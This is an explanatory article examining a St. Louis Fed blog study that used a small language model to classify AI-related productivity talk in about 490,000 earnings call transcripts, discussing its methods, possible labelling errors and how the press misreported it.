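# The St. Louis Fed Study of AI and Productivity Talk on Earnings Calls

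## What the study is and the ideas needed to follow it

*AI and Productivity* is a short study of how company executives talk about productivity. Aakash Kalyani, Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan published it on 31 July 2026 on the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the twelve regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They used a language model to sort sentences from about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, the conference calls on which listed companies discuss their results. The transcripts cover 5,198 US firms from 2000 through 2025. The share of sentences about productivity that mentioned AI rose from almost zero before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to roughly 15% by the end of 2025. About 95% of the sentences that linked AI to productivity referred to future gains. A standard measure of national productivity grew only 0.07% over the four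 quarters to March 2026.

The study is a blog post of a few pages. Some coverage called it a "Fed study", which overstates its official weight, because the blog carries a standing notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the St. Louis bank or the Federal Reserve System. The post is by Kalyani, an economist who joined the bank in 2023; Sullivan, who is a research associate there; and Ozkan, who was an economist and senior economic policy advisor at the bank.

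### Earnings calls as evidence

An earnings call usually takes place once a quarter, just after a company releases its accounts. Executives present the results and then take questions from financial analysts, who follow the company on behalf of investors. Most calls last between 45 minutes and an hour and are broadcast live over the internet. Economists now use the transcripts as data, and Kalyani has helped to develop the methods. *Economic Surveillance using Corporate Text* (2024), which he wrote with Hassan, Hollander and colleagues, makes the case for doing so. Company accounts mostly record the past, because reported earnings reflect news only gradually under accounting rules, and they give little indication of why something happened or what managers expect next. On a call, analysts can press managers on both. Much of the exchange is unscripted, and managers use less legal boilerplate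 than in written filings.

Earnings calls also cover news quickly. The Italian shoemaker Geox held its quarterly call within hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and analysts were already asking about embargoes and supply chains. Transcripts record what people expected at the time. An economist can read what executives said in 2023 about their hopes for AI, whereas a survey taken today would rely on their memories.

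To turn talk into numbers, Hassan and colleagues explicitly assume that, because a call is short, the time people spend on a topic reflects its importance to them. The simplest measure is the number of sentences on the topic divided by the total number of sentences in the call. Researchers can also divide by a narrower total, such as the number of sentences about risk. Hollander (2025) gives an example in *Economic Surveillance using Corporate Text*, a summary of the same research. In the third quarter of 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the average call worldwide contained 6.85 sentences about risk, of which 0.098, or 1.43%, concerned Brexit.

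The 15% in the St. Louis study is a share of this narrower kind, a percentage of productivity sentences only. The study's 910,955 productivity sentences average fewer than two per call, so AI could come up in a good part of productivity talk while taking up very little of the average call.

Executives on these calls are speaking to the people who decide what their company's shares are worth, so they have a reason to sound hopeful. Hassan and colleagues note that executives' vocabulary has grown more optimistic over the years, whatever the subject. US securities law also gives managers a "safe harbor", which protects forward-looking statements they make on a call. Hassan and colleagues consider this an advantage of the transcripts, because it lets managers speak more freely about matters that have not yet reached the accounts. It presumably also makes optimistic forecasts less risky to give.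 Productivity talk that leaves AI out is also mostly forward-looking, though less so than AI talk, so some of the focus on the future in AI talk must come from the setting.

### Two measures of productivity

Productivity measures how much a firm or country produces relative to what it uses. Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) also accounts for capital, such as equipment, software and buildings. TFP growth is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the distinction with three firms that dig trenches.

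Suppose the bakers work 40 hours a day between them, at $20 an hour, and their one oven costs $200 a day. Leaving flour aside, the bakery spends $1,000 a day and bakes 400 loaves, or 10 for each hour of work. The owner now buys a second oven, also at $200 a day, and output rises to 480 loaves. Labor productivity rises 20%, to 12 loaves an hour. But spending on labor and ovens also rises 20%, to $1,200, so the bakery still bakes the same number of loaves per dollar of inputs, and TFP does not change. The whole gain in labor productivity comes from capital deepening, meaning more equipment for each hour of work.

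The owner could instead have kept the single oven, moved the benches and changed the order of tasks so that fewer batches spoiled. If that also raised output to 480 loaves, labor productivity would again rise by 20%, and this time TFP would rise by 20% too.

In the week before a holiday, the same bakers might work harder and bake 480 loaves without a better method. TFP would jump and then fall back. Economists therefore also calculate utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes the effect of changes in how intensively workers and equipment are used. The national figure of 0.07% is growth in this adjusted measure.

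AI could raise a company's output in either of the two ways described for the bakery. The company might buy servers and software and get extra output roughly in line with what it paid, or it might use AI to find a better way of working. An executive who tells analysts that AI will make the company "more efficient" could mean either of these, or only that costs will fall. The post compares this loose use of the word with a strictly defined statistic, utilization-adjusted TFP. If every firm on the calls got its gains the way the bakery did with its second oven, the executives would be right about output per hour, but utilization-adjusted TFP would not change.

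A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) argue that AI appears to meet all three conditions and that such technologies, unlike ordinary innovations, add significantly to productivity growth for many years.

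### Why a central bank asks

Central banks consider inflation when they set interest rates, and productivity affects how fast an economy can grow before prices start to climb. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook explains that when workers produce more per hour, their pay can rise without raising the labor cost of each unit. The bakery that reorganized could raise pay from $20 to $25 an hour before a loaf cost more to make than the original $2.50. The bakery with two ovens could not, because the second oven has absorbed the gain. But people may start spending in expectation of productivity gains that have not yet arrived. Ozkan and his colleague Miguel Faria-e-Castro examined that case in the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), using a model of the US economy in which households and firms learn that productivity will be substantially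 higher in a year. Households expect higher incomes and spend more at once, firms invest a little more, and inflation rises before productivity does. If the gains then arrive, inflation falls back toward the Federal Reserve's 2% target, but if they do not, growth drops sharply and inflation stays high. At the Bank of England, Ambrosino, Chan and Tenreyro (2026), in *Productivity and inflation dynamics*, likewise conclude that higher productivity could raise or lower inflation, depending on whether demand or supply moves first and on how the central bank responds.

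Officials at the Federal Reserve disagree about how much to rely on AI's promise of higher productivity. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis bank, calls himself an optimist about AI. But in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), a speech he gave two months before the post came out, he warned against counting on future productivity to solve present inflation. He could see the demand in data centers, memory chips and share prices, but found the evidence for a lasting rise in productivity growth inconclusive. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, has been more hopeful. In a speech on 16 November, covered in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026), he argued that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. He also spoke of possible job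 losses and a fall in share prices, but did not mention inflation, even though many of his colleagues blame the building of data centers for faster price rises. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* task force is now studying AI and other general-purpose technologies to inform policy decisions. Whether executives describe gains in the past or future tense matters for setting interest rates, because a gain that a firm has already made adds to supply, while one that it only expects can add to demand first.

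### What came from the calls and what did not

Much of the attention the post received came through Lichtenberg's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Fed study*. Lichtenberg opened by writing that the research on earnings calls "confirms" what official data had shown for three years, that AI had not yet produced a measurable rise in aggregate productivity. According to the headline, the slow start also fits a century-old pattern. The opening and headline combine three claims from three different sources.

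Kalyani, Ozkan and Sullivan themselves measured only talk on earnings calls. They counted sentences and had a model label each one by whether it involved AI, whether it described productivity as rising or falling, and whether it was about the past, the present or the future.

Economists publish the national productivity figure on the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page and calculate it from data on the output, labor and capital of the whole US business sector. They don't use earnings call transcripts. The St. Louis Fed post quotes the figure in its opening paragraph as a contrast with the high hopes for AI, and credits the San Francisco bank. Some readers missed this, including Goryachev (2026), whose personal blog post *The Fed Just Fact-Checked Every AI Earnings Call. The Results Aren't Good* reported productivity growth of 0.07% per quarter "in that same set" of calls.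 That gets both the source and the period wrong, since the 0.07% is growth over a full year.

*Fortune*'s use of "confirms" is a milder version of the same mistake, because the calls cannot confirm a national statistic. They come only from listed companies, while the statistic also includes businesses that don't hold calls. The transcripts also stop at the end of 2025, while the 0.07% figure covers the four quarters through March 2026. Executives mostly talk about AI gains in the future tense, which is consistent with weak national figures but would be just as consistent with strong ones if the strength came from something other than AI.

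Ozkan and Kalyani compared AI with electricity and computers in an interview with Lichtenberg, not in the post. Ozkan recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and he said factories had needed several decades to reorganize around electric power before the benefit showed up in the data. Kalyani, who has studied the spread of new technologies in separate work, said this usually takes 20 to 30 years. Ozkan also suggested that some of AI's gains may not show up in the statistics, because whatever AI makes abundant will probably lose value. These are informed opinions and may well be right, but the analysis of 490,000 transcripts doesn't test them.

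The study also does not measure the productivity of the firms whose calls it covers. It contains no figure for any company's output per hour, before or after the company adopted AI. The researchers did not compare any executive's statement with what later happened at the firm, although Goryachev's title describes the Federal Reserve as fact-checking the calls. If two insurers both tell analysts that AI will make claims handling more efficient, and only one turns out to be right, their sentences still get the same labels. A third insurer that has already made the gain but never mentions it on a call adds nothing to the count.

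Such a check is possible in principle, because every labelled sentence is linked to a firm and a quarter. Hassan and colleagues recommend reading transcripts alongside company accounts. The St. Louis Fed post comes closest to this when it cites separate work by Kalyani and Huiyu Li, who found that investment grew faster at firms that spoke positively about AI. Investment is an input to production, so that result doesn't show whether those firms now produce more per hour.

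## How 490,000 transcripts became a set of labelled sentences

Kalyani, Ozkan and Sullivan took their transcripts from S&P Global, a financial data company, and began with 2000. That year, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, barred listed companies from explaining their results privately to chosen analysts and investors. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2025) recount in *Text as Data in Economic Analysis* that the rule made the earnings call the main place for such explanations.

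### How complete the collection is

The 490,000 transcripts come from 5,198 firms, an average of about 94 per firm. A firm that held one call every quarter from 2000 through 2025 would have 104, so the average firm appears to be missing only about ten.

An average of 94 transcripts per firm looks almost too high, because companies join the stock market, merge, go private and fail, and few stay listed for 26 years. If a fifth of the firms had been listed for only ten years and had 40 transcripts each, the other four-fifths would need about 108 each to reach that average, which is more than one per quarter over the full 26 years.

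Other collections have far fewer calls per firm. Hassan and colleagues used 379,227 calls from 12,805 firms around the world, or about 30 per firm. *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used between 120,000 and 150,000 calls from 5,513 companies over 72 quarters, or 22 to 27 per company. The St. Louis study's longer period explains only a small part of the difference.

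The sample may consist mainly of firms with long histories, which would give too little weight to younger companies, including many technology firms. Or the collection may hold more than one transcript for many firms in a quarter, because it includes other investor events or several versions of the same call. Duplicates would inflate the totals but would not change the percentages, unless the firms with duplicates talk differently from the rest. The St. Louis Fed post does not explain the figure, so 94 out of 104 does not reliably show 90% coverage. An average over the whole period also cannot show whether the early 2000s are as well covered as 2025.

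### One passage, step by step

To see what the researchers did with each transcript, suppose an insurer's finance chief tells analysts, "We have given our claims handlers an AI assistant. It should bring real efficiency to the department by next year. We aren't putting a number on that today."

The researchers first searched for words related to productivity, such as "productive" and "efficiency". They kept the search broad, knowing it would also catch irrelevant uses such as a "productive meeting". In this passage, the search finds "efficiency" in the middle sentence and extracts that sentence along with the ones before and after it.

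They then passed each matched sentence and its neighbors to a small open-source language model, which gave each match three labels. The correct labels for the insurer are that the discussion involves AI, productivity is rising, and the gain is still to come. The model also flagged matches that had nothing to do with the firm's productivity, and the researchers dropped them. This step should remove a mention of a "productive meeting", while the insurer's sentence stays as one entry in the data.

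The middle sentence does not contain the term "AI", so the model needs the sentence before it to identify what "it" refers to. But if the finance chief had gone straight from the AI assistant to a more efficient new warehouse, that context might have led the model to label the warehouse as an AI gain too. And if the assistant had come up three sentences earlier, the mention would have been outside the text given to the model.

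Removing the irrelevant matches left 910,955 productivity sentences, or about 1.9 per transcript. Jha and colleagues put a typical call at about 7,500 words, or 375 sentences at an assumed 20 words each, so productivity takes up roughly half of 1% of a call. The average of 1.9 doesn't show how many firms discuss productivity, because it would be about the same if every call contained two productivity sentences or if one call in five contained nine and the rest had none. The study's shares count sentences, so a firm with nine productivity sentences has nine times the weight of a firm with one.

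The post omits several details needed to repeat the work. It gives examples of the search words but not the full list, and it does not include the instructions to the model or the number of matches the model rejected. It also does not describe any step that separates executives' remarks from analysts' questions. If an analyst asks when AI efficiencies will reach an insurer's profit margins, the question contains a keyword and refers to the future, so it could be recorded as the company's own forecast.

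### What a language model adds to a word list

Economists have usually measured the tone of company documents by counting words. The standard tool is a dictionary that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011, which lists positive and negative words chosen for financial text. Kalyani and Li (2026) used it in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, the investment study that the St. Louis post cites. In each call, they found every sentence containing a phrase such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", subtracted the number of negative words in those sentences from the number of positive ones, and divided the difference by the total number of sentences in the call.

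Anyone can repeat such a count and get the same answer. But in the insurer's case, it would pick up only the sentence that contains "AI" and miss the one about efficiency. It can also count good news as bad. Hassan and colleagues give "decline" as an example of a negative word, so a "decline in handling times" would count against the insurer. Sentences with no listed word are classed as neutral, however plain their meaning. *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025) applied text-as-data methods to sentences mentioning AI and classed more than 30% as optimistic, 10% as pessimistic and the rest as neutral.

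Timing is even harder to identify with a word list. A researcher can search for "will" and "expect", but executives also use the present tense to talk about the future, as in "we are targeting lower handling costs". *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026), a study of news coverage of the Bank of Canada, combines a list of phrases such as "likely to remain" with FinBERT-FLS, a language model trained to recognize forward-looking statements even when they are not in the future tense. Kalyani, Ozkan and Sullivan used word matching only to find candidate sentences and relied on their language model alone to identify timing.

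*Text as Data in Economic Analysis*, which Kalyani co-wrote, warns about the drawbacks of this choice. A researcher who lets a language model decide what belongs to a topic gives up control over the definition, and different models may decide differently for reasons nobody can reconstruct afterward. The paper also warns of hindsight. A model that has learned about the Fukushima nuclear disaster may connect the place with the disaster even in a text written years before it. The paper generally advises using the simpler method where possible.

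The model in the St. Louis study could mislabel old remarks about "analytics" or "automation" as AI because people now use those words that way, but the results limit how common this mistake can be. *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, Monsanto's article for the trade publication IT Brew, puts the AI share of productivity sentences at 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022. Even if every one of those AI labels was wrong, false labels at that rate cannot explain a rise to about 15%.

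### Gains that the keywords miss

The language model can remove bad matches from the keyword search, but it cannot recover sentences the search missed. Suppose the insurer's finance chief says a year later, "We now settle with 40 people the claims that took 60 last year." If hours per person have not changed, labor productivity has already risen 50%. But the sentence will not enter the data unless the full keyword list contains some very ordinary words.

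Keywords work best for narrow subjects. Hassan and colleagues found that the word "Brexit" alone was enough to identify talk about Brexit, but they describe keyword lists as unwieldy for broad topics. Productivity is a broad topic, and managers can describe it through staff numbers, waiting times, output per shift or costs.

The St. Louis study's keyword search may miss past gains more often than future ones. A manager who has already made a gain can describe it in claims settled or days saved, while one who is still hoping for it has fewer facts to offer and may use words like "efficiencies". Nobody has shown that executives talk this way, but if they do, the search would make AI talk look more forward-looking than it is, even with perfect labelling afterward. To test this directly, people could read a random sample of sentences that mention AI but contain none of the keywords, and look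 for productivity gains.

A more recent study with a very similar design has the same gap. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) searched 33,064 regulatory filings by large US companies for AI terms, took one sentence of context on each side of each match, and had a small language model label whether the company was already using AI. Karasan tested the search by checking that it found planted sentences containing the listed terms, but acknowledges that this does not show how much AI talk the list misses.

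### Past, present or future

Many sentences on earnings calls refer to more than one time. "The efficiency gains we saw last quarter should continue into next year" reports one gain and predicts another. "We are seeing early signs that the assistant could make our people more efficient" has a present-tense verb, but the gain is only a possibility. The St. Louis Fed post does not explain how the model was supposed to handle such sentences.

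Cleveland and Bearman (2026), in *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings*, examine why sentences like these are difficult to label. In several earlier studies they review, agreement between human raters was only about 0.82 to 0.85, on scales where 1 means complete agreement. For example, two raters labelled the Facebook post "I just watched Oprah and am posting what it was about" as past, and one labelled it as present. Cleveland and Bearman blame vague instructions for much of the disagreement and recommend giving raters worked examples. One possible rule, which they illustrate with a sentence that has a past, a present and a future clause, is to assign the whole sentence to the latest of the three times. Under that rule, the insurer's remark about gains that "should continue" would count as future, and the gain already made would not be counted.

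General statements such as "AI is a huge efficiency opportunity for our industry" cause a different problem, because they report no gain and make no definite forecast. Karasan's labels included separate categories for general and uncertain passages, whereas the St. Louis post mentions only past, present and future. This could matter a good deal for AI. Karasan found that passages describing AI already in use fell from about 26% of AI passages in 2017–2022 to 13% in 2023–2025, and that most of the growth in the other passages was in general or uncertain statements rather than plans and pilots. Karasan studied company filings, which are more formal than calls, so the proportions may not be the same for calls. But if the St. Louis model labelled vague enthusiasm as "future", some of the apparent forecasts are general statements with no timetable.

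The post names the labelling model as "Qwen3-3B", but the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists no release of that name, so it is also unclear which model was used. The name could be a mistake for Qwen3-4B, the older Qwen2.5-3B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only about 3 billion of them at a time.

The St. Louis model's exact name would be useful because these candidates might differ a good deal in accuracy. In *FinGREAT*, Mehra, Routledge and colleagues (2026) had 44 models sort 483 passages from annual reports into 11 kinds of accounting relationship and compared the answers with those of human experts. Among models from Qwen's later 3.5 series, the one with 2 billion parameters got 42% right, the one with 4 billion got 69%, and one with 35 billion, which uses 3 billion at a time, got 79%. Size was not the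 only influence, since two models from other developers, both with about 3 billion parameters, got 48% and 67%. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 93%. These percentages don't estimate the St. Louis model's accuracy, because sorting passages into 11 accounting categories is a different task from choosing among three time categories.

An older test comes closer to the task itself. *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?* (Guo, Xu and Yang, 2023) used sentences from annual reports that people had marked as forward-looking or not. FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, scored 0.88 out of 1 after further training on 2,600 of them. ChatGPT, given only written instructions, scored 0.65, GPT-4 scored 0.57 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 0.37. These general models are all long out of date, and a small model from 2025 may do far better. But GPT-4 did worse than the weaker ChatGPT,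 so general ability was evidently not enough. FinBERT probably gained from seeing which sentences people had marked as forward-looking. The St. Louis authors may have given their model good examples too, but the post does not include its instructions.

### What labelling errors would do to the results

Kalyani, Ozkan and Sullivan report no comparison between the model's labels and those of human readers. Such checks are common in this kind of work, though they vary in rigor. Jha and colleagues published their instructions to ChatGPT and read about 1,000 calls alongside its answers. They also repeated the analysis with other models, and with names and dates removed to guard against hindsight. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) used a language model to find AI use in earnings calls and compared the results with job advertisements. The two sources largely agreed on which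 industries were using generative AI.

Reading a sample by hand can reveal errors that the totals don't show. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, compared a model's labels with 474 passages that a person had annotated. The model found 91% of the passages that mentioned an AI supplier, but a third of the passages it flagged as mentioning one did not. It also flagged 40 passages as describing harm from AI, and none of them did. The researchers then hand-checked every passage in the full collection that the model had given the harm label.

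A short formula shows how such errors could affect the St. Louis results. Let *f* be the true share of sentences about future gains. Let *s* be the rate at which the model labels those sentences as future, and *e* the rate at which it wrongly gives the same label to sentences about the past or present. Then:

observed share = *s* · *f* + *e* · (1 − *f*)

Rearranging gives the true share:

*f* = (observed share − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

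Suppose the model labels 98% of future sentences correctly (*s* = 0.98) but also labels 30% of non-future sentences as future (*e* = 0.30). These values are illustrative, though an error in this direction is plausible if the model tends to label mixed and vague sentences as future. In the study, the model labelled about 95% of AI-related productivity sentences and about 75% of other productivity sentences as future. The true share would then be (0.95 − 0.30) / 0.68, or about 96%, for the AI-related sentences and (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.68, or about 66%, for the others.

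The AI figure hardly changes because there are so few AI sentences about the past or present to mislabel as future. Out of 1,000 AI sentences, about 956 would really be about the future, and the model would miss 19 of them. It would wrongly label 13 of the other 44 as future, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The figure for other sentences is much more sensitive to *e*, as the following calculations show, with *s* held at 0.98.

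| Past or present sentences wrongly labelled future (*e*) | True future share, AI-related sentences | True future share, other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 74% |
| 30% | 96% | 66% |
| 60% | 92% | 39% |

If the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, the real gap between AI talk and other productivity talk is wider than the 20 points observed. But the rates might differ, because the model could have learned in training that people usually discuss AI as something to come, and so favour the label "future" whenever the term appears. For this to explain the whole gap, with the other values as in the first example, the model would have to mislabel about 89% of the AI gains that had already happened or were under way. That error rate would be extraordinarily high, but only a check on AI sentences could rule it out.

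The model's labels are less reliable for the few sentences it did not label as future. In the example, it would label 50 of every 1,000 AI sentences as past or present, but 19 of those 50 would really be about the future. More than a third of that group would therefore be misleading as evidence that AI has already brought benefits.

Errors would also make changes over time look smaller. The authors plan to track whether AI talk shifts from expected gains to realized ones. With the same illustrative error rates, a true fall of 10 percentage points in the forward-looking share would appear as a fall of only about 7 points.

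Karasan's study shows how to correct for such errors. A human annotator labelled 1,000 of its 26,279 passages, and Karasan used the differences between the annotator's labels and the model's to adjust the totals, weighting each difference by the number of passages it represents. If the annotator reads one passage in 50 from a group and finds three that the model wrongly labelled as current use, the estimate of current use for that group falls by 150. The human labels also had problems. A later AI-assisted review changed some of the annotations on 68 of the first 200 passages.

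A simple random sample would not work well for the St. Louis data. If the true forward-looking share is about 96%, 1,000 randomly chosen AI sentences would include only about 44 on past or present gains, too few to measure *e* precisely. Karasan drew extra passages from the categories where errors mattered most and weighted them back to their true proportions. The St. Louis researchers could do the same by having people read a few hundred AI sentences with each timing label and a similar number of non-AI sentences.

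## What executives said about AI and productivity

Executives spent somewhat more of their earnings calls on productivity in 2025 than before the pandemic. Kalyani, Ozkan and Sullivan measured this as the share of sentences in each transcript that concerned the firm's productivity. The share dropped sharply in 2020, when, according to the St. Louis Fed post, firms were preoccupied with demand, supply chains and labor market disruption. It then recovered and kept rising.

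Each point on the study's chart averages one quarter with the three before it, which smooths out sudden changes. If the average call went from two sentences about productivity to one for a single quarter, the chart would show a drop only to 1.75. The real drop in early 2020 was therefore probably steeper than the chart shows.

### AI's share of productivity talk

The study's best-known result is AI's share of productivity sentences, which was 1.5% in the fourth quarter of 2022. It rose quickly in 2023, levelled off in 2024 and climbed again in 2025, reaching 15.6% in the fourth quarter, according to Monsanto.

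The 1.5% for the fourth quarter of 2022 is a slightly awkward starting point because OpenAI released ChatGPT during that quarter, on 30 November. If the researchers dated calls by the day they took place, most of the quarter's calls came before the release. If they dated them by the quarter whose results executives were presenting, most took place in early 2023, and the 1.5% already includes some of the early excitement about ChatGPT.

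Executives talked more about productivity overall during these years, so the AI share did not rise merely because the total shrank. But AI may account for all of that growth. For example, if executives spoke 100 productivity sentences in 2019, almost none of them about AI, and 110 by the end of 2025, 15% of them about AI, then sentences about other ways to raise productivity would have fallen from about 100 to about 94. At that AI share, other productivity talk would have grown only if the total had risen by more than about 18%. The post says only that firms talk "somewhat more" about productivity.

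Some of the new talk about AI may also come from executives relabeling technology they already discussed. An insurer that called its claims software "automation" in 2019 could call much the same software "AI" in 2025. The study would count that as a move toward AI even if the insurer's claims process had changed little.

Other research shows a similar rise. Mirova's *Corporate Responses to Generative AI* summarizes a study by Jia, Li, Ma and Xu of 6,163 calls held by 2,015 firms. The share of calls that discussed generative AI rose from 0.34% in the third quarter of 2022 to 9.25% soon after ChatGPT came out.

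The financial data company FactSet regularly counts how many companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, mention "AI" on their earnings calls. Butters (2023), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Q2 Earnings Calls*, found 177 for the second quarter of 2023. By the first quarter of 2025, the count had been above 200 for five quarters in a row but was still only 210, according to FactSet. One quarter later it was 287, as Butters (2025) reported in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI” Over the Past 10 Years*. FactSet's measure is cruder than the St. Louis Fed's because it covers only large companies and gives a passing mention as much weight as an hour of discussion. But it has the same quick rise, flat stretch and second rise as the St. Louis series, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the language model or the choice of productivity keywords.

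### From "generative AI" to "AI tools"

The researchers also counted two-word phrases in the sentences they had collected. In 2023 the most common AI phrase was "generative AI". From 2025 "using AI" and "AI tools" became more common and "generative AI" less so. The post calls the older phrase passive and vague, which implies that executives had moved on to describing practical use.

That is a reasonable reading, but the change could also have a simpler cause. In 2023 a speaker may have needed the word "generative" to distinguish ChatGPT and similar systems from older kinds of AI, and two years later everyone on the call would have assumed it. "AI tools" can also refer to products a company sells. If a software firm tells analysts that its AI tools will make customers more efficient, the model should drop the sentence, which is not about the firm's own productivity, but could easily keep it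 by mistake.

A company can also use AI without having gained anything from it yet. A sentence such as "We are using AI tools in claims handling and expect efficiencies next year" contains both of the newer phrases but still counts as describing a future gain. Sentences like this would explain how the vocabulary became more practical while the timing of the gains stayed the same.

### Mostly about the future

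The labels for timing and direction cover all quarters from 2000 through 2025.

| What the sentence described | AI-related productivity sentences | Other productivity sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A gain expected in the future | about 95% | about 74% |
| Productivity increasing | 95% | 75% |
| No change in productivity | at most about 5% | about 20% |
| Productivity decreasing | negligible | a small share |

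Executives put most productivity gains in the future, whatever the source, but they did so more often when talking about AI. About 95% of AI sentences were about future gains, compared with about 74% of other productivity sentences, a gap of roughly 20 percentage points. AI sentences were about a fifth as likely as the others to describe something that had happened or was happening (5% against 26%).

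Both groups of sentences run from 2000 through 2025, but the AI sentences are more concentrated in recent years. The study has an average of about 35,000 productivity sentences a year. If AI's share averaged 0.5% through 2022 and 8% in the next three years (both guesses), about 4,000 of the AI sentences would come from the first 23 years and 8,400 from the last three. The AI figure therefore mostly describes the period since ChatGPT, while the figure for other sentences is an average over all 26 years. If executives had become more forward-looking about everything, the gap between AI talk and today's non-AI talk would be smaller than 20 points. The post reports the same pattern in both 2023 and 2025, which makes this less of a worry.

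The kind of company could also matter. Technology firms mention AI more than most, and they may talk more about the future whatever the subject. The researchers have the data to remove this effect by comparing each firm's sentences about AI with its other sentences about productivity from the same year.

Lichtenberg reports that the 95% has held steady since 2023. Firms could still have made progress over those three years, because the number of sentences describing past or present gains grows with the total even if their share stays the same. For example, if executives spoke 1,000 AI-related productivity sentences in one year and 10,000 in a later one, and 5% described past or present gains each time, the number of such sentences would have risen from 50 to 500.

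Newcomers could also hide progress among firms that started talking about AI early. Suppose the early firms spoke 1,000 of the later year's 10,000 sentences, and half of those described past or current gains. If newcomers spoke the other 9,000 and talked only about the future, the overall share would still be 5%. The real effect was probably smaller. By FactSet's count, the number of large companies mentioning AI less than doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, so much of the growth must have come from companies that were already talking about it. Following the same firms from year to year would show how far each had moved from forecasts to results.

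An average quarter in the study has about 8,800 productivity sentences from about 4,700 calls. At that volume, AI's share of 1.5% in late 2022 equals about 130 sentences, and its share of 15.6% three years later equals about 1,370. If 5% of the AI sentences in each period described past or present gains, the number of such sentences rose from about seven a quarter to about 68. Even at the higher figure, no more than about one call in 70 would contain one. The true number of calls could be higher if the keywords missed gains that executives described in other terms.

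### Mostly positive

The model also labelled 95% of AI-related sentences as describing an increase in productivity, compared with 75% of the others. Together, the two 95% figures for AI mean that at least 90% of AI-related productivity sentences predicted an improvement. For other productivity sentences, the minimum is about 49%.

The label records the direction of an effect, but not its size or the executive's confidence in it. An executive who expects AI to save 1% of staff time gets the same label as one who expects to save 30%. The search also favored good news because it looked for words such as "efficiency". A publisher who fears that chatbots will take away its readers would have little reason to use that word.

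In an earlier post, first published in September 2024, Kalyani and colleagues examined all talk of AI and found much more mixed sentiment, with over 30% of sentences optimistic and 10% pessimistic. They found that the number of sentences mentioning AI had grown more than fivefold one year after ChatGPT's release. Firms also expressed more uncertainty about AI than before.

The 30% and the later 95% measure different things, so they don't show that optimism tripled. The earlier post rated the tone of all sentences about AI, including those about competition, regulation and new products, while the later one recorded whether AI-related productivity was going up or down. "We expect AI to reduce handling times" could count as neutral in the first and as an increase in the second. The two results are compatible because executives can be unsure what AI will do to their business as a whole and still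 expect it to make their own staff more efficient.

Chief information officers, who run companies' computer systems, sound more cautious when they are not addressing investors. Monsanto cites a March survey of them by Logicalis, a technology services company. In it, 94% said their organization's appetite for AI had grown over the past year, but 51% thought their organization was introducing AI too fast, and 55% were not confident that it had a clear AI plan for the next two to three years. The survey suggests that many of the people who have to deliver the gains have doubts that seldom come up when AI and productivity are discussed on earnings calls. The forecasts made on those calls could still be right, since a rushed project can still raise productivity.

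### AI talk on the 2026 calls

The transcripts in the St. Louis Fed study stop at the end of 2025. Other counts cover the 2026 calls, but they measure how widely companies talk about AI, not whether companies describe productivity gains as past or future.

The share of S&P 500 earnings calls that mention AI has almost stopped growing, by FactSet's count. In *More Than 65% of S&P 500 Earnings Calls for Q4 Cited “AI”*, Butters (2026) found the term on 331 of 485 calls, or 68%, for the fourth quarter of 2025. Companies held those calls between mid-December and 11 March, so most of them probably fall outside the St. Louis data. In a June update, Butters (2026) found the term on 337 of 498 calls for the first quarter of 2026, which was the highest number in ten years but still 68% of calls.

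The share of calls that mention AI can't rise much further in some industries. It was 97% in information technology, 94% in communication services and 92% in financials. Outside technology and finance, the figures imply that 197 of roughly 350 companies mentioned AI, or about 56%. A single mention is enough for a call to count, so companies could still be devoting more of each call to AI, and AI's share of productivity sentences could have kept rising after 2025.

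Investors did not clearly reward companies for mentioning AI. From the end of 2025 to June, shares of companies that had mentioned AI on their first-quarter calls rose by an average of 13.1%, compared with 7.7% for the rest. But their median rise was slightly smaller, at 5.5% compared with 6.2%, so a few very large gains must have pulled up their average.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs found in March that 70% of S&P 500 companies were talking about AI and about half were discussing it in the context of productivity, according to Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026). Large companies therefore often link AI to productivity, even though AI accounts for only about 15% of sentences about productivity in the much wider St. Louis sample.

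Goldman's count also hints at whether companies had already made gains from AI, because it is easier to put a firm number on a past gain than on a forecast. In March, 10% of S&P 500 companies described AI's effect on a specific use, such as customer support. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*, an article on Investing.com, reported that 11% put a number on such an effect during the second-quarter calls. The two counts may use different definitions, but they give little sign that large companies had moved from forecasts to results by the middle of 2026.

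## Whether firms' words match their spending and results

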